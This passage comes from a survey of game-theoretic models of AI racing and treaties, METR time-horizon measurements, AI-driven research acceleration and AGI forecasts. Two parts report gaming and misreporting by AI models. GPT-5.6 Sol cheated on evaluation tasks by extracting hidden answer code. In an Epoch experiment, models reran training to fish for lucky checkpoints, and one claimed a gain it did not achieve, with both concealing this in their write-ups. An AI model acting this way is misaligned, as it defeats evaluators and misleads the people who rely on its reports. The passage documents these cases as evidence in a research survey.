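Developers also choose how careful to be while they race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. When µ is large, winning depends more on capability than on cutting corners. The enmity between teams, e, ranges from 0, where they don't mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

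If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each of n teams chooses s = µ/(en), capped at 1, which means complete safety. More teams and more enmity both mean fewer precautions. The model's formulas give the following chances of disaster when µ = 2 and e = 1.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
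| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams usually raises the danger, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. In that case only weak teams gamble, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. At µ = 4 and e = 0.5, for example, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from about 4.7% to 4.0%.

Surprisingly, the danger in this model rises when teams know more about their own and each other's progress. A team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to skimp on precautions. This suggests a reason not to make AI companies reveal their progress, but the teams in the model choose their precautions once and can't respond to their rivals. Real companies watch each other for years, which changes the value of openness.

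### Rivals who can respond

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop, from zero up to a maximum speed. Safety advances at a fixed fraction, g, of that maximum. A disaster can occur only when the more capable firm is ahead of safety, and it permanently ends both firms' profits. A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capability improves and shrink at rate β as its rival's improves.

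Whether racing or pacing is stable depends on the "effective hazard", a single constant rate that summarizes the rising danger of an all-out race. If it is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't sustain permanent pacing when each responds only to the current state of the race. Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both stable. Above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and all-out racing is not. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1.

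The thresholds come from weighing a firm's gains from racing against the hazard. A firm that races instead of keeping level with safety gains extra speed of 1 − g. If its rival races too, each unit of progress raises the firm's profits at the net rate α − β, so below the lower threshold even a joint race leaves it better off than pacing. Progress it makes alone raises its profits at the full rate α. Once the hazard outweighs even this larger gain, a leading firm would rather slow down for a while, though its rival is still racing.

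So a grave enough danger can restrain selfish firms without government intervention. But these firms count only their own lost profits, so they may well keep racing at a level of risk the public would never accept. Slower safety progress also makes racing easier to sustain, which is a reason to worry about capabilities outpacing safety research.

Secrecy makes pacing harder. If a firm can hide its progress until it releases a model, it can build a lead before its rival responds. At moderate levels of risk, pacing may then last only if the rival's delay in responding is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedding evaluators in the companies could shorten this delay. Embedding evaluators is also the first step in Amodei's plan.

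Tan's *The Suicide Region* is bleaker. Standard investment theory predicts that people will wait when uncertainty is extreme, yet the United States and China are speeding up. In Tan's model, the shared risk of catastrophe does not affect either rival's choice. That would make sense if one side's restraint did nothing to reduce the danger, but in Fudenberg and Koh's model restraint can reduce it, because the rival may slow down in response.

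### How much one company can achieve alone

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). In the model, splitting the same total resources among more firms leads them to favour speed over safety, which raises existential risk. Above a critical number of firms, each one keeps racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

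This helps explain why company leaders ask for regulation while spending billions on AI. A rule that binds everyone reduces the pressure on each of them to sacrifice safety, so their requests may be both sincere and self-interested. The model also suggests that a company can slow its rivals by credibly committing to caution, though not necessarily by much.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, addresses that question by adding rivals to his single-regulator model. Three racing laboratories get through the same period of development in 18 months, with the same 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, they take 69 months and the risk falls to 6%. If only one laboratory slows to that pace, the others cut the share of compute they spend on making models more capable from 50% to 35%. The risk then falls from 75% to 57%,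 which is about 27% of the reduction under the common rule.

It is hard to imagine anyone accepting a delay of more than four years. If the common rule may add no more than 12 months, the lowest risk it can achieve is 47%. That is much higher than the 8% in Gan's earlier analysis of a single laboratory, mainly because safety research here stays at 5% of compute.

The laboratories in the model rush for two reasons. Each laboratory counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, and arriving earlier improves its chance of winning the commercial prize. Gan finds that the prize matters more in his main case, but he chose its strength so that the laboratories would spend half their compute on capability research, so the model can't confirm that the prize is what drives real companies. The size of the problem depends on the assumed danger. If racing carries a 25% risk instead of 75%,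 the gap between racing and the common rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21.

In the model, safety rules that don't limit speed leave much of the racing risk in place. Raising safety research to 25% of compute cuts that risk only from 75% to 54%, partly because the laboratories respond by racing harder. Combining the same safety share with a common speed limit cuts it to about 4%. Gan concludes that the accord six companies signed in September 2026, which sets no limit on speed, will not slow the race.

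### Catch-up time

A US law could impose a common rule on American companies but not on Chinese ones. *Agreements Have a Clock* therefore models a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower advances through its own research, which speeds up as its compute grows, and by learning from the leader, which closes about 10.6% of the capability gap each month. At the start, this learning accounts for 81% of the follower's progress.

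If the leader halts, the follower has less left to copy every month, and eventually only its own slow research moves it forward. It needs 12 months to draw level, twice its original lag. In a simplified version with constant research speed, the catch-up time is the lag multiplied by

(1 + u) ln(1 + u) / u,

where u is the follower's progress from learning divided by its progress from its own research at the moment the leader halts. If u is close to zero, the follower catches up in six months. If u is 3.9, so that learning supplies about 80% of its progress, it takes 12.

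Gan took both the lag and the catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's scenario and calculated how much of the follower's progress must come from learning, so the 12 months is not a measured figure. If the true lag were eight months instead of six, with the same catch-up time, learning would supply only about 58% of that progress. The calculation shows that a six-month lead could give a country a year to pause, but it does not show that the American lead over China does so.

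A leader with that much time can greatly reduce the risk by itself. In Gan's scenario, the global risk of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race. If the leader pauses for the first 12 months and does safety research, the risk falls to 29%. A joint pause of the same length lowers it only slightly further, to 27%. But an agreement allows a longer pause without the follower overtaking the leader, and a joint pause of 24 months lowers the risk to 7%.

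### Domestic limits that raise global risk

In the model, some limits on the leader's own companies make the world less safe. Under a monthly ceiling on risk, the danger from the leader's AI alone falls from 75% to 65%, but with the follower racing, the global risk rises from 80% to 97%. A rule that makes companies do their research with older models raises the global risk from 80% to 87%.

Both rules slow the leader mostly towards the end, when models are already very capable and each month is dangerous. This gives the follower time to catch up with a dangerous AI of its own and a weaker safety programme. Rules that spread the delay over the whole period work better. If the leader spends 5% of its compute on capability research and 25% on safety throughout, the global risk is 41%.

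These comparisons rest on Gan's assumption that once either country reaches AI better than top human experts, it can neutralise the threat from the other's AI. If each country's AI instead stays dangerous until that country finishes its own development, the risk is 99% when both race. The ceiling leaves it at 99%, the older-models rule lowers it to 97%, and even the joint 24-month pause lowers it only to 79%. So the finding that domestic limits can backfire is a good reason to check what a rule does late in development, but it isn't a general argument against national rules.

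### Why an agreement may run out of time

During a joint pause both countries stop improving their models, so the gap between them stays the same, but their compute keeps doubling every six months. A follower that secretly restarts later in the pause can therefore do more research each month and catch up sooner. This means the *response window*, the time the leader has to discover the breach and restart its own development, shrinks as the pause goes on.

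To deter cheating, inspections must make its expected payoff no higher than that of complying. Suppose inspectors discover breaches at an average rate of m a month, and the response window is w months. The chance that they fail to find a breach in time is e^(−mw). With the payoffs in the first table, a successful cheat gets 3.2, a cheat caught in time gets 1.0, as in a joint race, and a country that complies gets 2.5. Complying is at least as good as cheating when e^(−mw) × 2.2 is no more than 1.5, so mw must be at least 0.383.

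In the example, monitoring also costs each country 27 times m, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating instead of racing. So m can be at most 0.056 a month, and the window must be at least 0.383/0.056, or about 6.9 months.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Detection rate needed (per month) | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
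| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The catch-up time falls to 6.9 months at month 18.9. After that, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth, and both countries prefer to race, which has a payoff of 1.0. If monitoring costs half as much, a catch-up time of about 3.4 months is enough, and cooperation holds to month 31.8. By then the 36-month pause is so close to its end that the leader would restart on schedule before a cheating rival could catch up. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement can't start at all.

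In Gan's model, the growth of compute affects how long cooperation lasts far more than the speed of AI progress does. If compute doubles every three months, cooperation lasts only to month 10.9. If the full-speed period of development takes 36 months instead of 18, the end of cooperation barely moves, to month 19.1. Cooperation has a time limit because the pause stops research while the countries go on adding chips. An agreement that also capped compute would make cooperation last longer, though inspectors would then have to verify the cap too.

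Other terms can also make the agreement last longer. If both countries commit to the same safety research and inspectors verify it, cooperation becomes safer and therefore more valuable, and the agreement lasts until month 25.5. If the leader needs two months to restart after an alarm, it lasts only until month 10.9. Agreement is hardest between evenly matched rivals. A follower that starts six months behind but has as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, so no agreement is possible at the basic monitoring cost.

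The dates deserve little trust. Gan says he has no evidence to guide the values he puts on survival and control, and the example's catastrophe risks are milder than those in his own scenario. With the scenario's risks, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than join a race that dangerous, even after catching the follower cheating. Its threat to restart is therefore empty, so no amount of monitoring deters a breach, and cooperation is possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4. If full-speed development instead carries a 25% risk of catastrophe, a race is less dangerous, so an agreement is worth less and cooperation fails almost immediately.

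Monitoring that deters a calculating government also may not prevent a breach. At the start of the pause, it has only a 32% chance of catching one in time. To raise that to 90%, inspectors would need a detection rate of about 0.19 a month, more than three times what the countries in the example would pay for. Officials who misjudge their chances, or who care more about winning than the governments in the model do, might still cheat and would probably get away with it.

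### What makes an agreement hold

No world government exists to punish a country that breaks a treaty. According to a text from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, an injured country can go to the International Court of Justice, but nobody can make the offender defend itself there or accept the punishment. A treaty therefore has to be *self-enforcing*, meaning that each country does better by joining and complying than by staying out or cheating. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) finds that such treaties can achieve little when very many countries share a resource. That is mildly encouraging for AI, because an agreement between two countries might cover most frontier development.

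In a later paper, *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) argues that a treaty must enforce participation as well as compliance, because a country that faces penalties only if it signs can refuse to sign. Restrictions on trade with outsiders could address this, but Barrett warns that powerful restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy. He prefers separate, linked agreements on individual gases. For AI, a comparable approach might be to let only members buy advanced chips, or to agree on inspections before any limit to development.

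Combined with Gan's game, this means an agreement has to meet four demanding conditions. Every member has to gain more from the agreement than it loses through monitoring. Inspections have to become quicker or more frequent as compute grows. A country that discovers cheating has to want to carry out its threatened response. Joining has to be better than staying outside. Gan's game has only two countries, so it leaves out the possibility of a third that stays outside the agreement and learns from both.

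Meeting all these conditions makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. Joint racing remains an equilibrium of Gan's game even with monitoring, because a country that expects its rival to race does better by racing too. The models don't explain how two governments come to expect restraint from each other. Renewing a short agreement repeatedly might help, since each side would then have future cooperation to lose, but Gan does not model this.

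Gan also counts only the financial cost of monitoring. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whose work Gan cites, argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security. Inspectors who count chips and audit training runs might learn where a rival's data centres are vulnerable or how its best models work. In Gan's example, the agreement can't begin if monitoring costs rise by about three quarters, so a security risk as harmful as that increase would also prevent it.

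## Measurements of how fast capabilities are growing

People arguing about how quickly governments must act on AI repeatedly cite two doubling times, 7 months and 3.6 months. Both come from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and describe the growth of the same quantity, the time horizon. Their reliability depends on how METR measures the time horizon.

### How a time horizon is computed

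The staff start with tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can mark automatically. They pay skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. For most tasks, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the geometric mean of the successful times becomes the task's length. They then run an AI model on each task six times and fit a logistic curve to its successes and failures. The model's chance of completing a task of length t is

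p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where h is the time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people two hours, though AI agents usually finish several times faster than people do. That success rate is an average across tasks. GPT-5, with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR timed were new to the work, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who knew the project well would need less time.

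### From one hour to 27

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., March 2025) introduced the time-horizon measure. The best model then had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. It also reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a set of new, harder tasks. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people who had tried the same tasks.

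These figures are fairly consistent. Growth from one hour to 27 hours in 20 months is about 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months on average. Starting from 50 minutes shortens the average to 4.0 months. A steady doubling every 3.6 months would have raised the horizon from one hour to about 47 hours. Some mismatch is normal because a fitted trend uses many models, while the average uses only the first and last. A more serious problem is that the 50-minute and 27-hour figures come from different sets of tasks.

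Changing the tasks can change the measured speed of progress even when the models stay the same. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The measured doubling time for the period since 2023 fell by about a fifth.

| Basis of the estimate | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Models from 2019 to March 2025 | About 7 months |
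| Models since 2023, first task set | 165 days (5.4 months) |
| Models since 2023, enlarged task set | 131 days (4.3 months) |
| METR's estimate of November 2026 | About 3.6 months |
| First and last horizons only, March 2025 to November 2026 | 4.2 months |

METR needed harder tasks because the old ones had become too easy for the models. By May 2026 its staff were warning that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable. For example, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few very long tasks, and for many of them it had only a guess at how long a person would take. Getting better data by timing three people on each of 40 week-long tasks would take 4,800 hours of skilled work.

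In January, Cotra forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. In March, after seeing the result for Opus 4.6, she thought that forecast was much too low. In November, her colleagues measured a horizon of 27 hours on different tasks, which is close to her original forecast. Single results are too noisy to show whether the pace has changed within a few months.

The doubling time is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), redid the calculation while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by at most 10%, although a systematic error in those times could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. An error that inflates every horizon equally doesn't affect the growth rate, but one confined to the new tasks does. If the true figure for November were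 2.3 times shorter or longer than 27 hours, the average doubling time since March 2025 would be 5.6 or 3.4 months, respectively. Both are shorter than the earlier doubling time of seven months, which would have produced a horizon of only about seven hours.

Doubling the length of a task also adds more difficulty at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that each doubling adds the same amount. It found that tasks which take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. By March 2025 the best models had time horizons beyond this range. If they had kept improving at the same underlying rate, growth in their horizons should have slowed. Instead it sped up, which strengthens the case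 that underlying progress accelerated.

METR's staff must also decide what counts as a success. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The model's measured horizon depended heavily on how the staff scored such attempts. This problem could grow, because more capable models may find more ways to cheat.

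### A second measure

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks (standard tests) into one scale. The method resembles the one that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. In a related index that Epoch built for mathematics, the chance that model i answers question j correctly is

σ(a_j(θ_i − b_j)),

where σ turns any number into a probability, θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Because the fit estimates abilities and difficulties together, a new benchmark can join the scale when an old one becomes too easy.

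Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compared several possible trends on four measures. It found strong evidence of acceleration since 2023 on the capabilities index, METR's time horizon and the mathematics index. It found no such evidence on the fourth measure, which comes from a coding test that allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, though the data for that measure covered a shorter period.

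On the three measures that sped up, two straight lines fitted the data best, one for older models and one for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models arrived in 2024 and brought a one-off jump, then progress two to three times as fast as before. Several upward-bending curves also fitted well, so Epoch could not rule them out. The shape of the trend matters to governments as much as its speed, because two straight lines mean a faster but steady pace, while a curve that keeps bending upwards would give each new set of rule-makers less time than the last.

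There are signs of a second speed-up since then. METR's staff examined Anthropic's own version of the index, which includes models the company has not released. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores since October 2025 have grown at 1.9 times the rate of the preceding year and a half, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable methods give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR's staff included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4.

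Both the index and the time horizon show that progress has sped up since 2024. They probably also show a further speed-up since late 2025, but its size is much less certain. Some of the 1.9 may reflect the first speed-up, because the earlier period it is compared with begins in March 2024, before reasoning models existed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, also concedes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise an unchanged pace. The unreleased models make that reading hard to defend. The agreement between the two measures is also weaker evidence than it looks, because both rely heavily on programming and mathematics, which developers have deliberately trained their models to do.

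### Problems that nobody wrote as tests

The mathematical results of autumn 2026 are useful evidence from outside the benchmarks, because a model can memorise a benchmark's answers but not the answer to a problem that nobody has solved. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), lists several of these results. AI proved that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can become infinite in a finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. It also proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, about when quantum computers can be much faster than ordinary ones. OpenAI's models produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in one batch, many in a form that a computer can check.

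AI also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as computational complexity researcher Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The hypothesis held that a basic problem in logic takes exponentially longer to solve as it grows, and computer scientists had used it to argue that many other problems are hard. OpenAI published its refutation on 26 October with a computer-checked proof, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) dates the discovery of the core algorithm by Anthropic's own model to 16 October, so the two companies' models reached the result separately. This suggests that the best models had become able to solve such problems, which is more likely than a lucky accident.

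These results are hard to turn into a growth rate. Companies announce the problems their models solve but rarely say how many others the models attempted. Proofs can also be checked about as reliably as any intellectual work, so success with them is little evidence of how well models do work that nobody can check.

### How much AI research AI can do

People who expect even faster progress mostly expect it to come from automated AI research. The companies already report a good deal of acceleration. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures, among other things, how much staff used AI agents, how many lines of code they changed and how many experiments they ran. These counts measure activity, and agents could write ten times as much code without making the next model any better.

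METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised the METR team. The small team spent eleven weeks on internal data and interviewed about 15 of the company's employees. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the team tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it.

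This is better evidence than Amodei's word that AI now helps build its successors, because METR took no payment from Anthropic. But outsiders can't check the crucial part, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's staff found most informative, including the reasons for the 80% estimate. Anthropic said this material could help other developers.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra, who did not work on the assessment, argues that doubling a company's overall progress requires a much larger boost to its researchers:

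1. Capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. Suppose each used to contribute half of the growth. If compute keeps growing as before, methods must improve three times as fast for the total to double. Cotra allows for a factor of 2 to 3.
2. Better methods need both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, research output grows with the square root of labour, so a factor of 2 to 3 in output takes 4 to 9 times as much labour.
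3. The easiest ideas go first. After several months of faster progress, the boost needed to sustain it may be around tenfold.

Anthropic's employees informally report a boost of about twelvefold, which Cotra finds surprisingly close. The agreement is weaker support than it seems, because people are poor judges of their own productivity and the calculation is sensitive to labour's assumed share of research output. If that share is 70% instead of 50%, tripling output takes a boost of less than fivefold.

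AI models have done much worse in tests of whether they can do research by themselves. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment at Epoch AI in which two models tried to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. In the published method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Each AI model had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access, and neither had seen the researchers' paper.

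GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, or 35% on a generous reading that ignores how much its method slowed training. This gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement, although the model claimed one in its write-up. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and Fable 5 wrote in its working that this was "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Both concealed or played this down in their write-ups, so a human researcher would have to check everything they reported. Newer models that had probably seen the paper in training still fell short of its result, which suggests that carrying out ideas is a bottleneck as well as having them.

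*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) found a similar split between engineering and research. Agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had originally worked on those questions rejected both results.

The tests are small, and Epoch's is demanding because it compares models with a human method that had worked well enough to publish. No human team tried to match that method with the same budget, so nobody knows how often people would have failed. Owen and Bye say that recent models score far better than models would have a year earlier.

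The poor results are also compatible with a large speed-up at Anthropic, because an assistant that writes code and runs experiments can help a researcher a great deal even if the researcher has to choose the questions and spot the bad results. The tests are evidence against the idea that AI can already run the whole research loop without people. As long as it can't, human judgment limits how far the acceleration can compound. METR's staff saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted their analysis of the possible bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot assess it.

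The uncertainty matters for any rule that depends on a rate of progress. Anthropic's safety policy applies stricter scrutiny when AI plausibly makes progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. Cotra interprets METR's findings to mean that the company has already reached that rate. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is more cautious. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had passed an early-warning threshold. Because estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9, a company and its regulator could disagree in good faith about whether progress had reached a limit of 2.

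### Judgment and reliability

Developers can train models most intensively on tasks where a computer can check the answer, so progress may be slower on other tasks. In November METR's staff tested models on some tasks that need judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that they asked models to design new evaluations of AI and found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues found improvement on tasks that are hard to score, but nobody has a doubling time for those tasks that can be compared with the one for software.

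Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average against the standards Epoch sets for its employees. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the employee standard, although two of them were at the top of Epoch's capabilities index. A high score on the index therefore does not show that a model can take over a job.

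The time horizon also doesn't show how long a task a model can complete reliably. In the formula for the horizon, if β is 1, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time is a quarter of its horizon, and the length it completes 99% of the time is 1/99 of it. A 27-hour horizon then shrinks to less than 7 hours at 80% and about 16 minutes at 99%. METR doesn't measure the 99% figure, which would require many more tasks, but its staff expect it to grow at a similar rate to the horizon. If so, models would reach a given task length at 99% reliability about two years after their headline horizon reaches it, even with a doubling time of 3.6 months. Hospitals and banks may have to wait for that reliability, but someone looking for a weakness in a computer system may not, because a few failed attempts would do them little harm.

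Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from company data that the gap in real work is larger still. At 80% success, his ratios imply horizons of about 12 minutes for research work inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google. These are 133 and 177 times shorter than the 26.7-hour horizon he estimates for the best models by extrapolating from the capabilities index. But his 80% estimate is about as long as the longest horizon METR measured at 50% success, so much of the gap comes from the extrapolation. Real work may also include requests that nobody could fulfil, an objection Naam discusses. If the 80% horizon is really about 7 hours, a gap of perhaps 30-fold would remain, which is a good reason not to read "27 hours" as the ability to do more than three days of an employee's work.

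Naam's stronger point is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend would predict. Four months of data from one company is weak evidence, but if the pattern holds, a doubling time based on clean software tasks overstates how quickly AI is becoming more useful in ordinary work.

### Whether the trend will last

The data cannot show when growth will slow. METR's staff have found that an exponential curve fits the history of time horizons better than a straight line, but the early part of an S-shaped curve also looks exponential. Small changes in the data would greatly change the estimate of where an S-shaped curve levels off.

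The inputs to AI progress give a little more guidance. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar improves about 1.5-fold a year, spending on hardware grows 2.5-fold, and more efficient methods add another factor of 3. Together these make effective compute grow about 11-fold a year, which the researchers round down to 10. Spending cannot grow 2.5-fold every year for long, since ten years of it would multiply today's budgets by more than 9,000. If spending levelled off and the other two factors held, effective compute would grow 4.5-fold a year. Measured in doublings, that is about 60% of the present pace. If capability kept step with effective compute, a doubling time of 3.6 months would lengthen to nearly 6.

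Automated research could counter this slowdown by raising the yearly improvement in methods above the past factor of 3. If spending stopped growing, methods would have to improve about 7.5-fold a year to sustain the present pace, which is about 1.8 times as fast as in the past. Cotra infers a larger acceleration in methods than this at Anthropic. If her reading of the redacted evidence is right and the gains last, progress could continue at its present rate even after spending stops growing.

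## Forecasts and expert surveys

The argument for urgent action depends on how fast AI will improve over the next few years, and measurements of past progress cannot settle that. Forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive range from the late 2020s to the next century, partly because forecasters disagree about AI and partly because they answered different questions.

### What the dates refer to

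The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, runs monthly surveys about AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the institute's panel of 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists and technologists. It also surveys members of the public and superforecasters, people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments.

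The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 that asked a panel how likely it is that, before 2100, more than half its members will agree that AGI exists. To count as AGI, a commercial system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The median expert gave this an 80% chance. If it does happen, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039.

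The 2050 date applies only if AGI arrives this century. Together, the answers imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and a 20% chance by 2039.

The wording of a survey question can move a forecast by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, discusses a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. Automating all labour also requires employers to adopt the machines, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of 69 years. Many respondents probably had no settled view before they read the question. A year earlier, the same two medians had been 2060 and 2164.

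| Forecasters | Event | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines outperform humans at every task | 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Full automation of labour | 2116 |
| Institute's experts, spring 2026 | Panel majority agrees that AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Institute's superforecasters, spring 2026 | Panel majority agrees that AGI exists | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Users of the forecasting site Metaculus, early 2026 | AGI by the site's own, easier criteria | About 2033 |

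### The AI Futures Project's estimates

The AI Futures Project expects much faster progress. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team there wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, said in a July 2026 interview that his median date for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028 (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026).

The AI Futures Project's forecasts centre on a milestone it calls the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the team members' median dates for this milestone range from 2027 to 2030.

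In a later update, the AI Futures Project estimated the date separately from time horizons, company revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers. For the last of these, Kokotajlo estimates that AI currently makes programmers at the leading companies twice as fast, a gain of 1. He assumes that this gain doubles every five months and that the milestone corresponds to a 20-fold speed-up, a gain of 19. Getting from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which points to mid-2028.

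The starting value for the speed-up is uncertain. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, from a METR study, as roughly a lower bound, and starting there would move the date to about 2030. Surveys of Anthropic's employees, after a correction for one unusually strong model, suggest that the gain doubles every 3.5 months, which would bring the date forward to late 2027. The employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them, but exaggerating by the same factor each time would not affect the doubling time.

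All three methods give similar dates, which the team finds somewhat encouraging. But the same few people chose the inputs for all three, and acknowledge that they may have leaned towards their existing views. The forecasts also assume that AI develops as fast as technically feasible, with no government slowing it down.

The 18-month period and 75% risk in Gan's models come from *How to pace the US frontier*, which gives these numbers only "for the sake of example" and describes both the speed and the difficulty of making AI safe as highly uncertain. Kokotajlo thinks it more likely than not that AI would turn on people under current conditions, so 75% may be close to his own view, but it is still a judgment. Even the paper's target of 40% under enforced risk limits is alarming, because it would allow each of three companies to run about a 1% risk every month of permanently disempowering humanity.

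### How well forecasters have done

Nobody has a track record of predicting AGI, but forecasters have one on smaller questions. When the expert panel has been wrong recently, it has mostly expected slower progress than occurred.

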